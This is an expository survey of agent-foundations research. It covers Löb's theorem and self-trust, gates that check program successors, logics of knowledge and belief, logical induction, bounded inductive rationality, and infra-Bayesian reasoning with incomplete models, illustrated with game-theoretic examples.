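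The second version chooses one response at a time while remaining uncertain about the others. Suppose someone asks this agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability p to its other choice being red, pressing red has an expected payoff of $5p and pressing green $10(1 − p), so it presses red whenever p is above 2/3. Such an agent may well want to rewrite itself.

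Demski and colleagues' first theorem about this version assumes that such cases don't occur. They criticise this assumption as a "bold and unjustifiable" belief by the agent that its own decisions are good, and go on to look for weaker assumptions. Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle, but the self-trust it blocked is now assumed.

### Checking successors from outside

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider automatic gates that must always halt and either accept or reject a proposed successor to the current program. Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. By the diagonal argument, no such gate accepts exactly the successors that score higher than the current program. If the current program scores 0, the gate is wrong about a candidate that runs the gate on its own code and outputs 0 if accepted and 1 if rejected.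 A gate that tosses coins can't do this either, even if it may be wrong a third of the time, because a deterministic program could try every sequence of tosses and take the more probable verdict.

This result matters for proof-based agents, though it doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. An agent that accepts a successor only after proving in a sound system that it is good will never accept a bad one, but Moser and colleagues show that it will also fail to accept infinitely many good ones. Accepting some of these would require a proof that the current program runs forever, and no such system can prove every truth of that kind. This limitation is less serious than the Löbian obstacle, which stops an agent from approving even an exact copy of itself.

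A gate can be exact if it measures only what programs do within a fixed number of steps, but the updates it approves may then together make the program worse. In Moser and colleagues' construction, the first program solves all ten tasks, but none within the step limit. Each update makes the program solve one more task within the limit and stop solving another altogether. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program solves has fallen from 10 to 5. None of this involves self-reference or an opponent. Occasional checks with a higher step limit would reveal the loss.

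### Logics of knowledge and belief

Logicians had already met the problem when studying what an ideal reasoner can know. In 1963, Richard Montague considered a theory that includes arithmetic and a predicate K for "known". The theory proves Kφ → φ for every φ, because whatever is known is true. Whenever it proves φ, it also proves Kφ. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence d is provably equivalent to ¬Kd, "nobody knows this sentence".

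1. Kd implies d, because knowledge is true, and d implies ¬Kd.
2. So Kd implies its own denial, and the theory proves ¬Kd.
3. It therefore proves d, which is equivalent to ¬Kd.
4. By the rule, it proves Kd, which contradicts line 2.

Richmond Thomason extended the difficulty to belief in 1980. He allowed an agent's beliefs to be false, but assumed, roughly, that she believes that whatever she believes is true, that she draws the logical consequences of her beliefs, and that when she believes something, she also believes that she believes it. It follows, by the reasoning behind Löb's theorem, that she believes every statement.

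*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, S5 and KD45, have this problem once their languages include self-referential sentences. In KD45, for instance, an agent's beliefs are consistent, so the logic proves B⊥ → ⊥, where B stands for "believes" and ⊥ for a contradiction. The agent therefore believes this implication, and Löb's theorem gives B⊥, which means she believes a contradiction.

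Deriving Löb's theorem requires positive introspection, the axiom that an agent who believes φ believes that she believes it, or that an agent who knows φ knows that she knows it. Ahrenbach presents two new logics without this axiom. He also leaves out negative introspection, because positive introspection could be derived from it.

| Axiom | S5 and KD45 | Ahrenbach's logics |
|---|---|---|
| Kφ → φ | Yes | Yes |
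| Beliefs are consistent | Yes | Yes |
| Kφ → KKφ and Bφ → BBφ | Yes | No |
| ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ and ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | Yes | No |
| Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ | No | First logic |
| Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ | No | Both logics |

The last two axioms partly replace introspection. In the first logic, someone who believes that the café is open can't believe that she doesn't know this. The second logic rules out only her knowing that she doesn't know this. A stronger axiom, that she believes she knows whatever she believes, would restore positive introspection and therefore Löb's theorem.

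These changes don't remove Montague's contradiction. Ahrenbach keeps the principle that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, and he insists that a logic for humanlike agents should include self-referential sentences. These assumptions are enough for Montague's four steps. The logics avoid Löb's theorem, but they are consistent only if the language excludes sentences like d.

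One could instead give up Kφ → φ, as one must when □ means "provable in PA". Ahrenbach considers this but leaves it for later work, because it would break with a long philosophical tradition about knowledge. Giving up the principle would at least keep Löb's theorem, which cooperation between two FairBots depends on. Ahrenbach leaves open whether players who reason in his own logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

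## Giving probabilities to facts not yet worked out

An agent that acts only on proofs knows nothing about another program's move until it finds a proof about that move. Mathematicians, by contrast, often think a conjecture very likely long before anyone has proved it. An agent that has read an opponent's code but can't run it in time needs similar estimates. Its uncertainty is logical, because the opponent's move already follows from what the agent knows.

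### Why ordinary probability doesn't allow this

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why a person might not know what a computer will print. They may not know its input, which might depend on a coin toss, or they may know the input and the program but not have done the calculation. Bayes' theorem deals with the first case. In the second, there is nothing left to observe, and thinking alone should change their beliefs.

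Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. Others later proposed applying the rule only after someone has proved the implication, but this leaves open what the probability should be before then. The betting arguments for the laws of probability have the same weakness, since a bookmaker can make a sure profit from anyone who doesn't know a mathematical fact that the bookmaker knows.

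A faster computer isn't enough for an agent that has to predict agents as powerful as itself. By the diagonal argument, no computable distribution can give probability 1 to everything Peano arithmetic (PA) proves and 0 to everything it refutes. If one did, a program could use it to calculate the probability that the program outputs 1, and then output whichever of 0 and 1 was less likely. But PA proves what the program outputs, so the distribution would have to give that output probability 1, which is a contradiction.

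### A distribution that can almost describe itself

Even an agent with unlimited computing power would still face the problem of forming beliefs about its own beliefs. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász considered a probability assignment P over the sentences of a language that has a symbol for P itself. P can't be certain of all its own exact values. To see why, let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1/2".

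1. If P(G) is below 1/2, P is certain of this, and so of G. Then P(G) = 1.
2. If P(G) is 1/2 or more, P is certain that G is false. Then P(G) = 0.

Both cases are contradictory. Christiano and his co-authors therefore asked only that, for all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Now P(G) can be exactly 1/2. P assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for every narrower interval around 1/2, but it assigns probability 1/2 to P(G) being slightly below 1/2. This error is smaller than any positive real number, but it is enough to avoid the contradiction that the liar sentence would otherwise cause.

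MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language containing arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. The result's proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as does the proof that reflective oracles exist. It shows that a suitable P exists but not how to compute one, and the diagonal argument shows that no suitable P can be computed. The proof also doesn't select one P from the many that qualify. Because P already gives every theorem probability 1, the result handles self-reference but not uncertainty about unfinished calculations.

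### Sentences as shares

Logical induction revises the probabilities day by day, so they don't have to be right from the start. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the sentence's current probability. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process reveals theorems. By day n, for example, it might have revealed every theorem that PA can prove in at most n characters.

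The traders are programs. On day n, a trader has time polynomial in n, such as n³ steps, to write an order specifying how many shares of each sentence it would buy or sell at any given prices. The amounts must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A trader's holdings have a possible value for each way of assigning true or false to sentences that the theorems revealed so far haven't ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

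Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day can lose at most $4.50 before the proof appears, and afterwards gains 50 cents a day forever. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, one share of each costs 50 cents in total, and the pair is certain to be worth at least $1.

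### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. On day n, the algorithm does the following.

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. It makes versions of each with budgets of $1, $2 and so on, and scales down their orders so that no version can lose more than its budget.
3. It combines all the orders into one, in which the version of trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.
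4. It searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

Step 4 always succeeds. Suppose we adjust a set of prices by raising each one by the number of shares the combined order would buy, or lowering it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 and 1. Because the orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain. The algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds a set close enough to these prices.

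The combined trader's total gains therefore never exceed $1. If any single trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, because the losses of all the others cost it at most $2. So no single trader exploits the market.

### "My price today is below 1/2"

Suppose Nora's beliefs are the prices of a logical inductor. Pavel can calculate them, and each day he goes to North exactly if her price for "Pavel goes to North today" is below 1/2. The sentence is therefore true exactly if its own price is below 1/2, so no price is correct. At 40 cents, for example, the sentence is true and a buyer gains 60 cents, while at 60 cents it is false and a seller gains 60 cents.

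A trader that bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or more would trade at every price the market could set. This trader is not allowed, because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. A similar trader that is allowed might buy one share at 49 cents, sell one at 51 cents, and change its order gradually in between, so that it does nothing at 50 cents.

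The price tends to 1/2, roughly for the following reasons.

1. Suppose it were below 0.45 on infinitely many days.
2. A trader could buy a share at such prices, and gradually smaller amounts at higher prices, down to nothing at 0.49. It would buy only when the sentence is true, and would gain at least 51 cents per share.
3. If it waited for each payout before buying again, it would never risk more than a small fixed sum. Its gains would have no limit, so it would exploit the market.
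4. The price is therefore below 0.45 on only finitely many days. A trader who sells shows the same for prices above 0.55, and the argument works for any other margin.

Each day's price is still a definite number, so the sentence is either true or false. But the price is so close to 1/2 that no polynomial-time trader can systematically profit from guessing which side it is on. If the sentence instead says that its price is below 0.8, the price tends to 0.8, and the proportion of days on which the sentence is true keeps returning to about 80%.

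However, these well-calibrated beliefs don't help Nora meet Pavel. If she goes to North when the price is at least 1/2 and to South otherwise, he avoids her every day. A reflective oracle would answer at random here, but the inductor's prices are deterministic, and Pavel has enough time to compute them exactly. Nora would need a source of randomness that he can't predict.

### Learning ahead of proof

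The price of every sentence converges to a limit, because otherwise a trader could keep buying the sentence at a low price and selling it at a higher one. These limits satisfy the ordinary laws of probability and assign probability 1 to every theorem.

An agent facing another program needs good estimates sooner than that. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general, and running the program on input n takes 2ⁿ days. For large n, the price of "it prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is already close to 1 on day n. If it kept falling below 0.9, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying and waiting for the run to finish. The same applies to any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, however hard they are to prove. Where there is no pattern, the price reflects how often such statements are true. If no fast method can predict the 2ⁿ-th digit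 of π, the probability that it is a 7 tends to 10%.

Levine suggests using such prices in program games. Before any proof is available, they would give a player a probability that its opponent will cooperate. This could help against opponents that are too complicated for a proof search like DupocBot's. But this approach wouldn't always determine the outcome. Suppose two programs play a series of games, and each cooperates if the market price for the other's cooperation is above 1/2. Prices near 1 make both programs cooperate, prices near 0 make both defect, and a trader can't profit by correcting the prices in either case.

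### Knowing and trusting its own beliefs

A logical inductor learns what its own prices are. It assigns a price to the statement that today's price for a given sentence is between a and b. The price of that statement tends to 1 if the sentence's price is clearly inside the range, and to 0 if it is clearly outside. The margin that counts as "clearly" shrinks to zero over time.

It also learns to trust its later prices. Its probability for a sentence today approaches what it expects the probability to be later. In addition, and roughly speaking,

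P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

Suppose the greenhouse robot had such beliefs and learned that tomorrow it would be more than 95% sure that an action is safe. It would then be at least about 95% sure today, without repeating tomorrow's reasoning. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on proofs from taking the corresponding step.

The inequality can't hold exactly for every sentence. Let φ be "tomorrow's price for φ is below 1/2". If tomorrow's price is above 1/2, φ is false, so today's probability for φ conditional on such a price should be 0. The actual theorem avoids this by softening the condition, giving less than full weight to prices only slightly above p. Today's beliefs can therefore improve on tomorrow's for paradoxical sentences like φ.

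For any computable function f, an inductor based on PA assigns a probability that approaches 1 as n grows to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) characters. But its probability that PA is consistent, which covers proofs of every length, stays below 1 even in the limit.

### What no computable method can provide

These guarantees all concern the long run, and the probability assigned to a particular sentence may be absurd for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues show that there is no computable bound on how long a theorem's probability takes to approach 1. With such a bound, a program could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do. It would search both for a proof and for a day on which the sentence's probability was lower than the bound allows for a theorem. One search would always succeed, because the probability of anything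 unprovable tends to a value below 1.

The algorithm is also extremely slow, since it eventually has to simulate every polynomial-time trader. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do, and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task needs.

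A better algorithm couldn't remove every limit. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic whose language could express scientific hypotheses, which requires it to include arithmetic. He also wanted its probabilities to be accessible, ideally to a computer. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that these aims conflict. They examine a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed in 1982, which gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. This is much stronger than uncomputability, since formulas of arithmetic can define every limit-computable function and many others.

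Gaifman and Snir's own remedy was to require definable probabilities only for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetic that made the language rich. Definable assignments do exist if one requires certainty only about provable sentences, but they still aren't computable.

Logical induction avoids these results because only each day's prices have to be computable, and they needn't be fully coherent on any day. It also gives up certainty about some true generalisations, such as the consistency of PA. Demanding that certainty can lead to errors elsewhere, as Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in work from 2013 that MIRI released as a report in 2014. They considered a reasoner with computable beliefs who comes to accept every true sentence of the form "for every m, ψ(m)", where a program can check each case. Under some further plausible conditions,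 that reasoner will reject some true sentences of the form "for every m there is a k such that ψ(m, k)".

### Choosing by auction

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. An agent that uses these probabilities to maximise its expected payoff faces the five-and-ten problem again. If it never takes the $10, traders who bet that taking it would yield nothing never lose money. Exploring at random would correct the probabilities, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) don't want rationality to depend on being able to randomise, so in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* they judge an agent only by the rewards it actually receives.

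In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two options. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent chose, the other would have paid more, so an agent that knew all the logical facts and chose the better option would, like Nora, contradict itself.

The agent in the theory faces a long series of such problems. In each round, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis likewise consists of a recommended option and an estimated reward for each round. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

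- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, over these tests, the total reward falls further and further short of the total promised.

In the example, following the hypothesis "take the first option and expect 1/2" always yields the reward it predicts, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates are therefore eventually at least 1/2, and its average reward must be too. Since the second option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent learns to take the first option almost always. For the same reason, it learns to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, and only the closed box in repeated versions of Newcomb's problem.

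Such an agent can be built as an auction. Each hypothesis has wealth and bids either the reward it promises or its whole wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so none is excluded forever, but the total allowance per round shrinks to zero.

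Suppose only two hypotheses compete in the example: the first recommends the first option and promises 1/2, and the second recommends the second option and promises 1. The second hypothesis can win only when it has saved more than 1/2, and then it loses everything it bid. With the allowances above, it wins about seven times in the first million rounds, and each wait between wins is about seven times as long as the one before.

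The auction needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it evaluates. This is unavoidable, because a hypothesis with as much time as the agent could always recommend an option the agent was not going to choose and predict a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that prediction. But this kind of agent doesn't need its opponent in its hypothesis class, because its hypotheses only recommend actions and needn't describe the rest of the world.

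Oesterheld and colleagues reject the common alternative of minimising regret, the gap between one's reward and that of the best option. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses A, and option B always gives p/4 more than A. An agent certain to choose A gets 0.75, but its regret is 0.25 because B would have given 1. Minimising regret therefore favours being certain to choose B, which leaves no regret but gives only 0.25.

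### Games between inductive agents

When two such agents play the same game over and over, each eventually earns at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. Conversely, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players strictly more than their guaranteed amounts, some pair of such agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the guaranteed amount is 1, so both players may end up cooperating almost always.

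The proof shows how the agents can keep cooperating despite the testing. Suppose both estimate a reward of 1.5 and cooperate in nearly every round. They use shared randomness to select a few rounds in which one agent tests every hypothesis that promises more than 1.5 while the other agent defects. The hypothesis "defect and expect 3" therefore earns only 1 in each test, and its record keeps getting worse. The agents earn nearly 2 on average, so their estimate of 1.5 is not too high.

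The agents try to maximise only the current round's reward, so fear of losing later rewards isn't why they cooperate. By contrast, Oesterheld and colleagues note that players who minimise regret, or who best-respond to the frequencies of past moves, necessarily end up defecting. But their construction requires each agent's tests to coincide with the other's defections. The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with the criterion, but patterns close to permanent defection are compatible with it too, and the theorem doesn't show that agents designed separately will reach cooperation.

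In matching pennies, the criterion is weaker still. A player who always shows heads or always shows tails might lose every time, so she can guarantee herself only −1. The theorem therefore allows a pair of agents whose coins match in about 90% of rounds, which gives the row player an average of 0.8 and the column player −0.8. An agent can meet both conditions and still do far worse than someone who tosses a fair coin. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of play converge to an equilibrium.

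## Working with a deliberately incomplete model

An agent that predicts by Bayes' rule needs hypotheses that give a probability to everything it might observe, including the parts it doesn't understand. An incomplete model fixes some features of the world and allows every probability distribution that agrees with them. "On a rainy day, Pavel goes to North with probability at least 0.8" is an incomplete model because it leaves open both the weather and what Pavel does on dry days. Nora can know this rule without knowing the rest of his program, and the rule can be true even if none of her complete hypotheses describes him correctly.

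### Learning a pattern in part of a sequence

When each even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it and the odd bits follow no rule, the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn the pattern in the even bits, as Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). Learning to label pictures of letters is a similar task, because the label depends on the picture in a fairly simple way but no simple rule determines which picture comes next.

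For some of these sequences, the predictor's probability for the correct even bit never converges to 1. Kusum explains that the proof defines the odd bits using the predictor's forecasts.

The predictor fails when it does not learn that the sequence will continue. The mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and the rest is the probability that the sequence ends. Suppose the predictor gives 0.6 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong bit and 0.399 to the end of the sequence. Dividing the first two numbers by their sum raises the probability of the correct bit to about 0.998. Lattimore and colleagues proved that a predictor normalised in this way always learns the pattern, which implies that even the ordinary predictor's probability for the wrong bit tends to zero.

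Their theorem covers any computable rule that is correct whenever it makes a prediction. They left open whether the normalised predictor also learns rules that hold only with some probability, such as each even bit repeating the previous one 70% of the time.

### A predictor that can correct its own forecasts

Kusum answers this question for a predictor that mixes all the machines sharing a reflective oracle. An incomplete model now specifies, after every possible history, a lowest and a highest probability that the next bit is 1. Kusum proves that if a program can compute these bounds, the predictor's forecasts almost surely approach the range between them when the bits come from any process that respects the bounds.

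For example, let the odd bits record whether it rains and the even bits whether Pavel goes to North. After rain, the range for the next bit is 0.8 to 1. For every other bit, it is 0 to 1.

1. Define a comparison hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecast when it is inside the range and otherwise moves it to the nearest end. If the predictor says 0.6 after rain, the comparison hypothesis says 0.8.
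2. A machine with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts, so the comparison hypothesis belongs to the predictor's own class.
3. By the usual bound for mixtures, the predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the comparison hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, say 100 bits, or 69.3 in natural logarithms.
4. Whenever the predictor says 0.6 after rain, the comparison hypothesis gains at least 0.0915 on average. The expected number of such days is therefore at most about 760.

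This limit is the same for any weather, including weather that no machine could have generated. Step 2 fails for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor because its forecasts are only limit-computable, so Lattimore and colleagues' question remains open for the normalised version.

Kusum also proves that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence. If the predictor keeps making forecasts near 70%, about 70% of the bits that receive those forecasts are 1s in the long run. But on dry days, Nora has no rule that supports any particular forecast, and a player who relies on a forecast can lose badly.

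### Choosing by the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is a way to act on incomplete models. It represents beliefs with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. The set must contain its own limits and every weighted average of its members. The agent finds each plan's lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set, then chooses the plan whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

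Suppose Nora plays two rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program and has read only one line of its code. From that line, she knows that if she cooperates in round 1, the program will cooperate in round 2 with probability at least 0.8. She knows nothing about its first move or its response to a defection.

| Nora's plan | Worst case in round 1 | Worst case in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
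| Cooperate, then defect | 0 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Cooperate, then cooperate | 0 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Defect, then defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Defect, then cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Nora cooperates first and then defects, which guarantees her 2.6 on average. A Bayesian has to guess what the missing code does. If the Bayesian puts the probability that the program cooperates after a defection above 0.3, defecting twice looks better. But if the program punishes defection, defecting twice earns at least 0.6 less than Nora's plan.

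In matching pennies, the worst-case rule gives a player a reason to toss a fair coin, which Nash equilibrium didn't. If she shows heads with probability p and knows nothing about her opponent, her worst expected payoff is −|2p − 1|. This is highest at p = 1/2, provided the opponent can't see how her coin lands before choosing. The rule works less well for the two friends who only want to eat together. If neither knows anything about the other, each goes to North half the time, and they meet only half the time.

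Kosoy told Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that averaging over the credal set leads back to ordinary Bayesianism, where a wrong guess about one part of the world can spoil what the agent learns about another. Suppose that 90% of the odd bits are 1s, and that each even bit repeats the last one 70% of the time. Hypothesis A is right about the even bits but treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses. Hypothesis B is right about the odd bits but treats the even bits as fair coin tosses. Each pair of bits typically multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 1.33, so a Bayesian with only these two hypotheses becomes certain of B and never learns the pattern in the even bits. The incomplete hypothesis "each even bit repeats the last one 70% of the time" is true whatever the odd bits do.

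### Updating without breaking the plan

A worst-case agent can contradict its own plan if it updates by conditioning every distribution in the set on what it has observed. Suppose Pavel eats at North with probability 1/3, and otherwise eats at South or at his desk. Nora knows nothing about how he chooses between those two. At noon she looks at his desk, joins him if he is there, and otherwise goes to one of the cafés. She gets 1 if they eat together and 0 otherwise.

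Let d be the probability that he is at his desk, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. If she plans to go to North when the desk is empty, she finds him with probability 1/3 + d, which may be as low as 1/3. If she plans to go to South, she finds him with probability (2/3 − d) + d = 2/3, whatever d is. So she plans to go to South.

Now she sees that the desk is empty. If she conditions each distribution on this, the probability that he is at South may be as low as 0, while the probability that he is at North is at least 1/3. She therefore goes to North, even though her plan had already allowed for everything she has learned.

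The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by recording what the plan would have earned in the cases that didn't happen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as adding an offset to each distribution. In this example, only the two extreme values of d matter.

| | Probability of North | Probability of South | Offset | Value of going North | Value of going South |
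|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| d = 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The worst values are now 1/3 for North and 2/3 for South, as they were before she looked, so she keeps to her plan. In general, the rule also rescales the results so that a guaranteed payoff of 1 still counts as 1. When there is only one distribution, it reduces to Bayes' rule. Kosoy acknowledges that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already proposed an equivalent rule in different terms. Nora's consistency with her earlier plan depends on still counting lunches at a desk she knows to be empty. Someone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities should matter will object to this.

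Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. Because they had told the agent exactly how the prediction depends on its policy, nothing was left uncertain, so the result shows the benefit of choosing whole policies, not of worst-case reasoning.

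### What the agent can be sure of learning

A learning agent starts with a class of incomplete hypotheses, and the guarantee requires at least one of them to be true. It compares the agent's rewards with the value V of a true hypothesis, which is the most that someone who knew that hypothesis could be sure of earning per round on average. Over T rounds, the regret is

R = T × V − expected total reward.

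If R grows more slowly than T, any shortfall of the agent's average reward below V shrinks to zero. In repeated two-round matches like Nora's, V is 2.6 per match. If a stronger hypothesis in the class is also true, such as that the program always cooperates, the agent has to do as well as that hypothesis allows, which is 6 per match. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that low regret on every hypothesis forces the agent to exploit opponents who aren't hostile.

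The guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent will do as well as the best plan in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a result that rules out such a guarantee in some multi-step problems, where regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved the first regret bounds in this series, for agents that repeatedly choose among options ("arms") with unknown credal sets. For an important linear class, the bound grows as √T over T rounds. Appel and Kosoy improved this bound's dependence on the number of unknown parameters. They also proved a √T bound for learning in environments with finitely many states, where the previous bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000. But their algorithms aren't computationally efficient.

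### How much computing it takes

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first fast algorithm for a linear case. The agent chooses a point in a ball and observes an outcome in another ball. Unknown linear equations restrict the average outcome for each choice, and an adversary can pick any outcome distribution that satisfies them.

1. The learner keeps a region of the combinations of choice and average outcome that it considers possible. The region starts small.
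2. It makes the choice with the best worst case within the region. This is optimistic, because the region may leave out bad outcomes that the adversary is allowed to pick. If the region contains no outcome at all for some choice, the learner tries that choice.
3. It repeats the choice and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the region, it enlarges the region.

The learner never has to discover outcomes that the adversary could have picked but doesn't, and it enlarges the region only about log T times. In this simple version, its regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). A refined version penalises outcomes outside the region instead of ignoring them, and stops repeating a choice as soon as the averages look wrong. Its regret grows roughly as √T, which no algorithm can improve on except by logarithmic factors.

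Small changes make the problem NP-hard, for instance if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart) instead of a ball. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large class of other problems for which no fast algorithm is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where the best choice is easy to find once one knows the true hypothesis, but learning to choose well is still hard. An incomplete model can therefore be difficult to use even when it is much shorter than a complete one.

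### The cost of caution

Aryal and colleagues measured this drawback with two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents had to. The table gives results for the Bayesian agent that always takes the action it currently estimates to be best.

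| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent against a badly wrong prior but had no advantage over using a good one. In the mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent's regret equals the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times, at 0.4 each. The comparison therefore supports worst-case choice only when a modeller has little confidence in any prior and the possible loss is very large.

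A defender can reply that the agent was cautious because its model left so much open. If narrower hypotheses are added to the class, a learner with low regret must exploit them when they are true. But it can do this only if testing them is safe, and here a single test might lose the learner 1,000. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their own agent's regret still grows in proportion to T.

### Which programs does the universe run?

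Infra-Bayesian physicalism applies these ideas to an agent's place in the world. AIXI's hypotheses describe only what the agent will observe, so using a law of physics requires a complicated translation from particles to camera pixels. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over the camera, so every pixel goes black. For such an agent, the hypothesis "the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black" is only slightly more complicated than the ordinary laws, although a physicist would dismiss it at once.

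A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from outside, together with the outputs of all programs. It may link the two, for example by including a screen that shows the output of program p. The agent then looks for itself in that universe.

1. To find out whether the universe runs p, suppose first that p outputs 0 and then that it outputs 1. In each case, keep only the part of the credal set that agrees.
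2. If the physical world looks completely different in the two cases, the universe runs p. If it looks the same, one can't conclude that it does. Partial overlap gives a probability.
3. Now let p be the agent's own source code, with the sight of a red room as input. If the world would differ according to which hand the agent then raised, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

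Kosoy and Appel hold that a single probability distribution is inadequate for the comparison that determines whether a program p is running. The comparison needs a hypothesis that leaves p's output open without assigning it a probability. With a single distribution, nearly every program counts as running, just as there is no useful sense in which a universe could fail to run "2 + 2". The agent must also leave its own future choices open in this way, or it can't meaningfully ask what would happen if it chose differently.

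When the agent evaluates a policy, it supposes that its program follows that policy. The supposition applies to every exact copy, so two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma should compare 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperate. No modeller has to decide whose output to replace. This doesn't settle what happens between programs that are similar but not identical. Kosoy told Filan that she didn't yet have a good solution for several agents that can read each other's code. She and Appel also hadn't proved any bounds on the physicalist agent's losses, though she expected simple bounds for agents that can find out which universe they are in without losing much.

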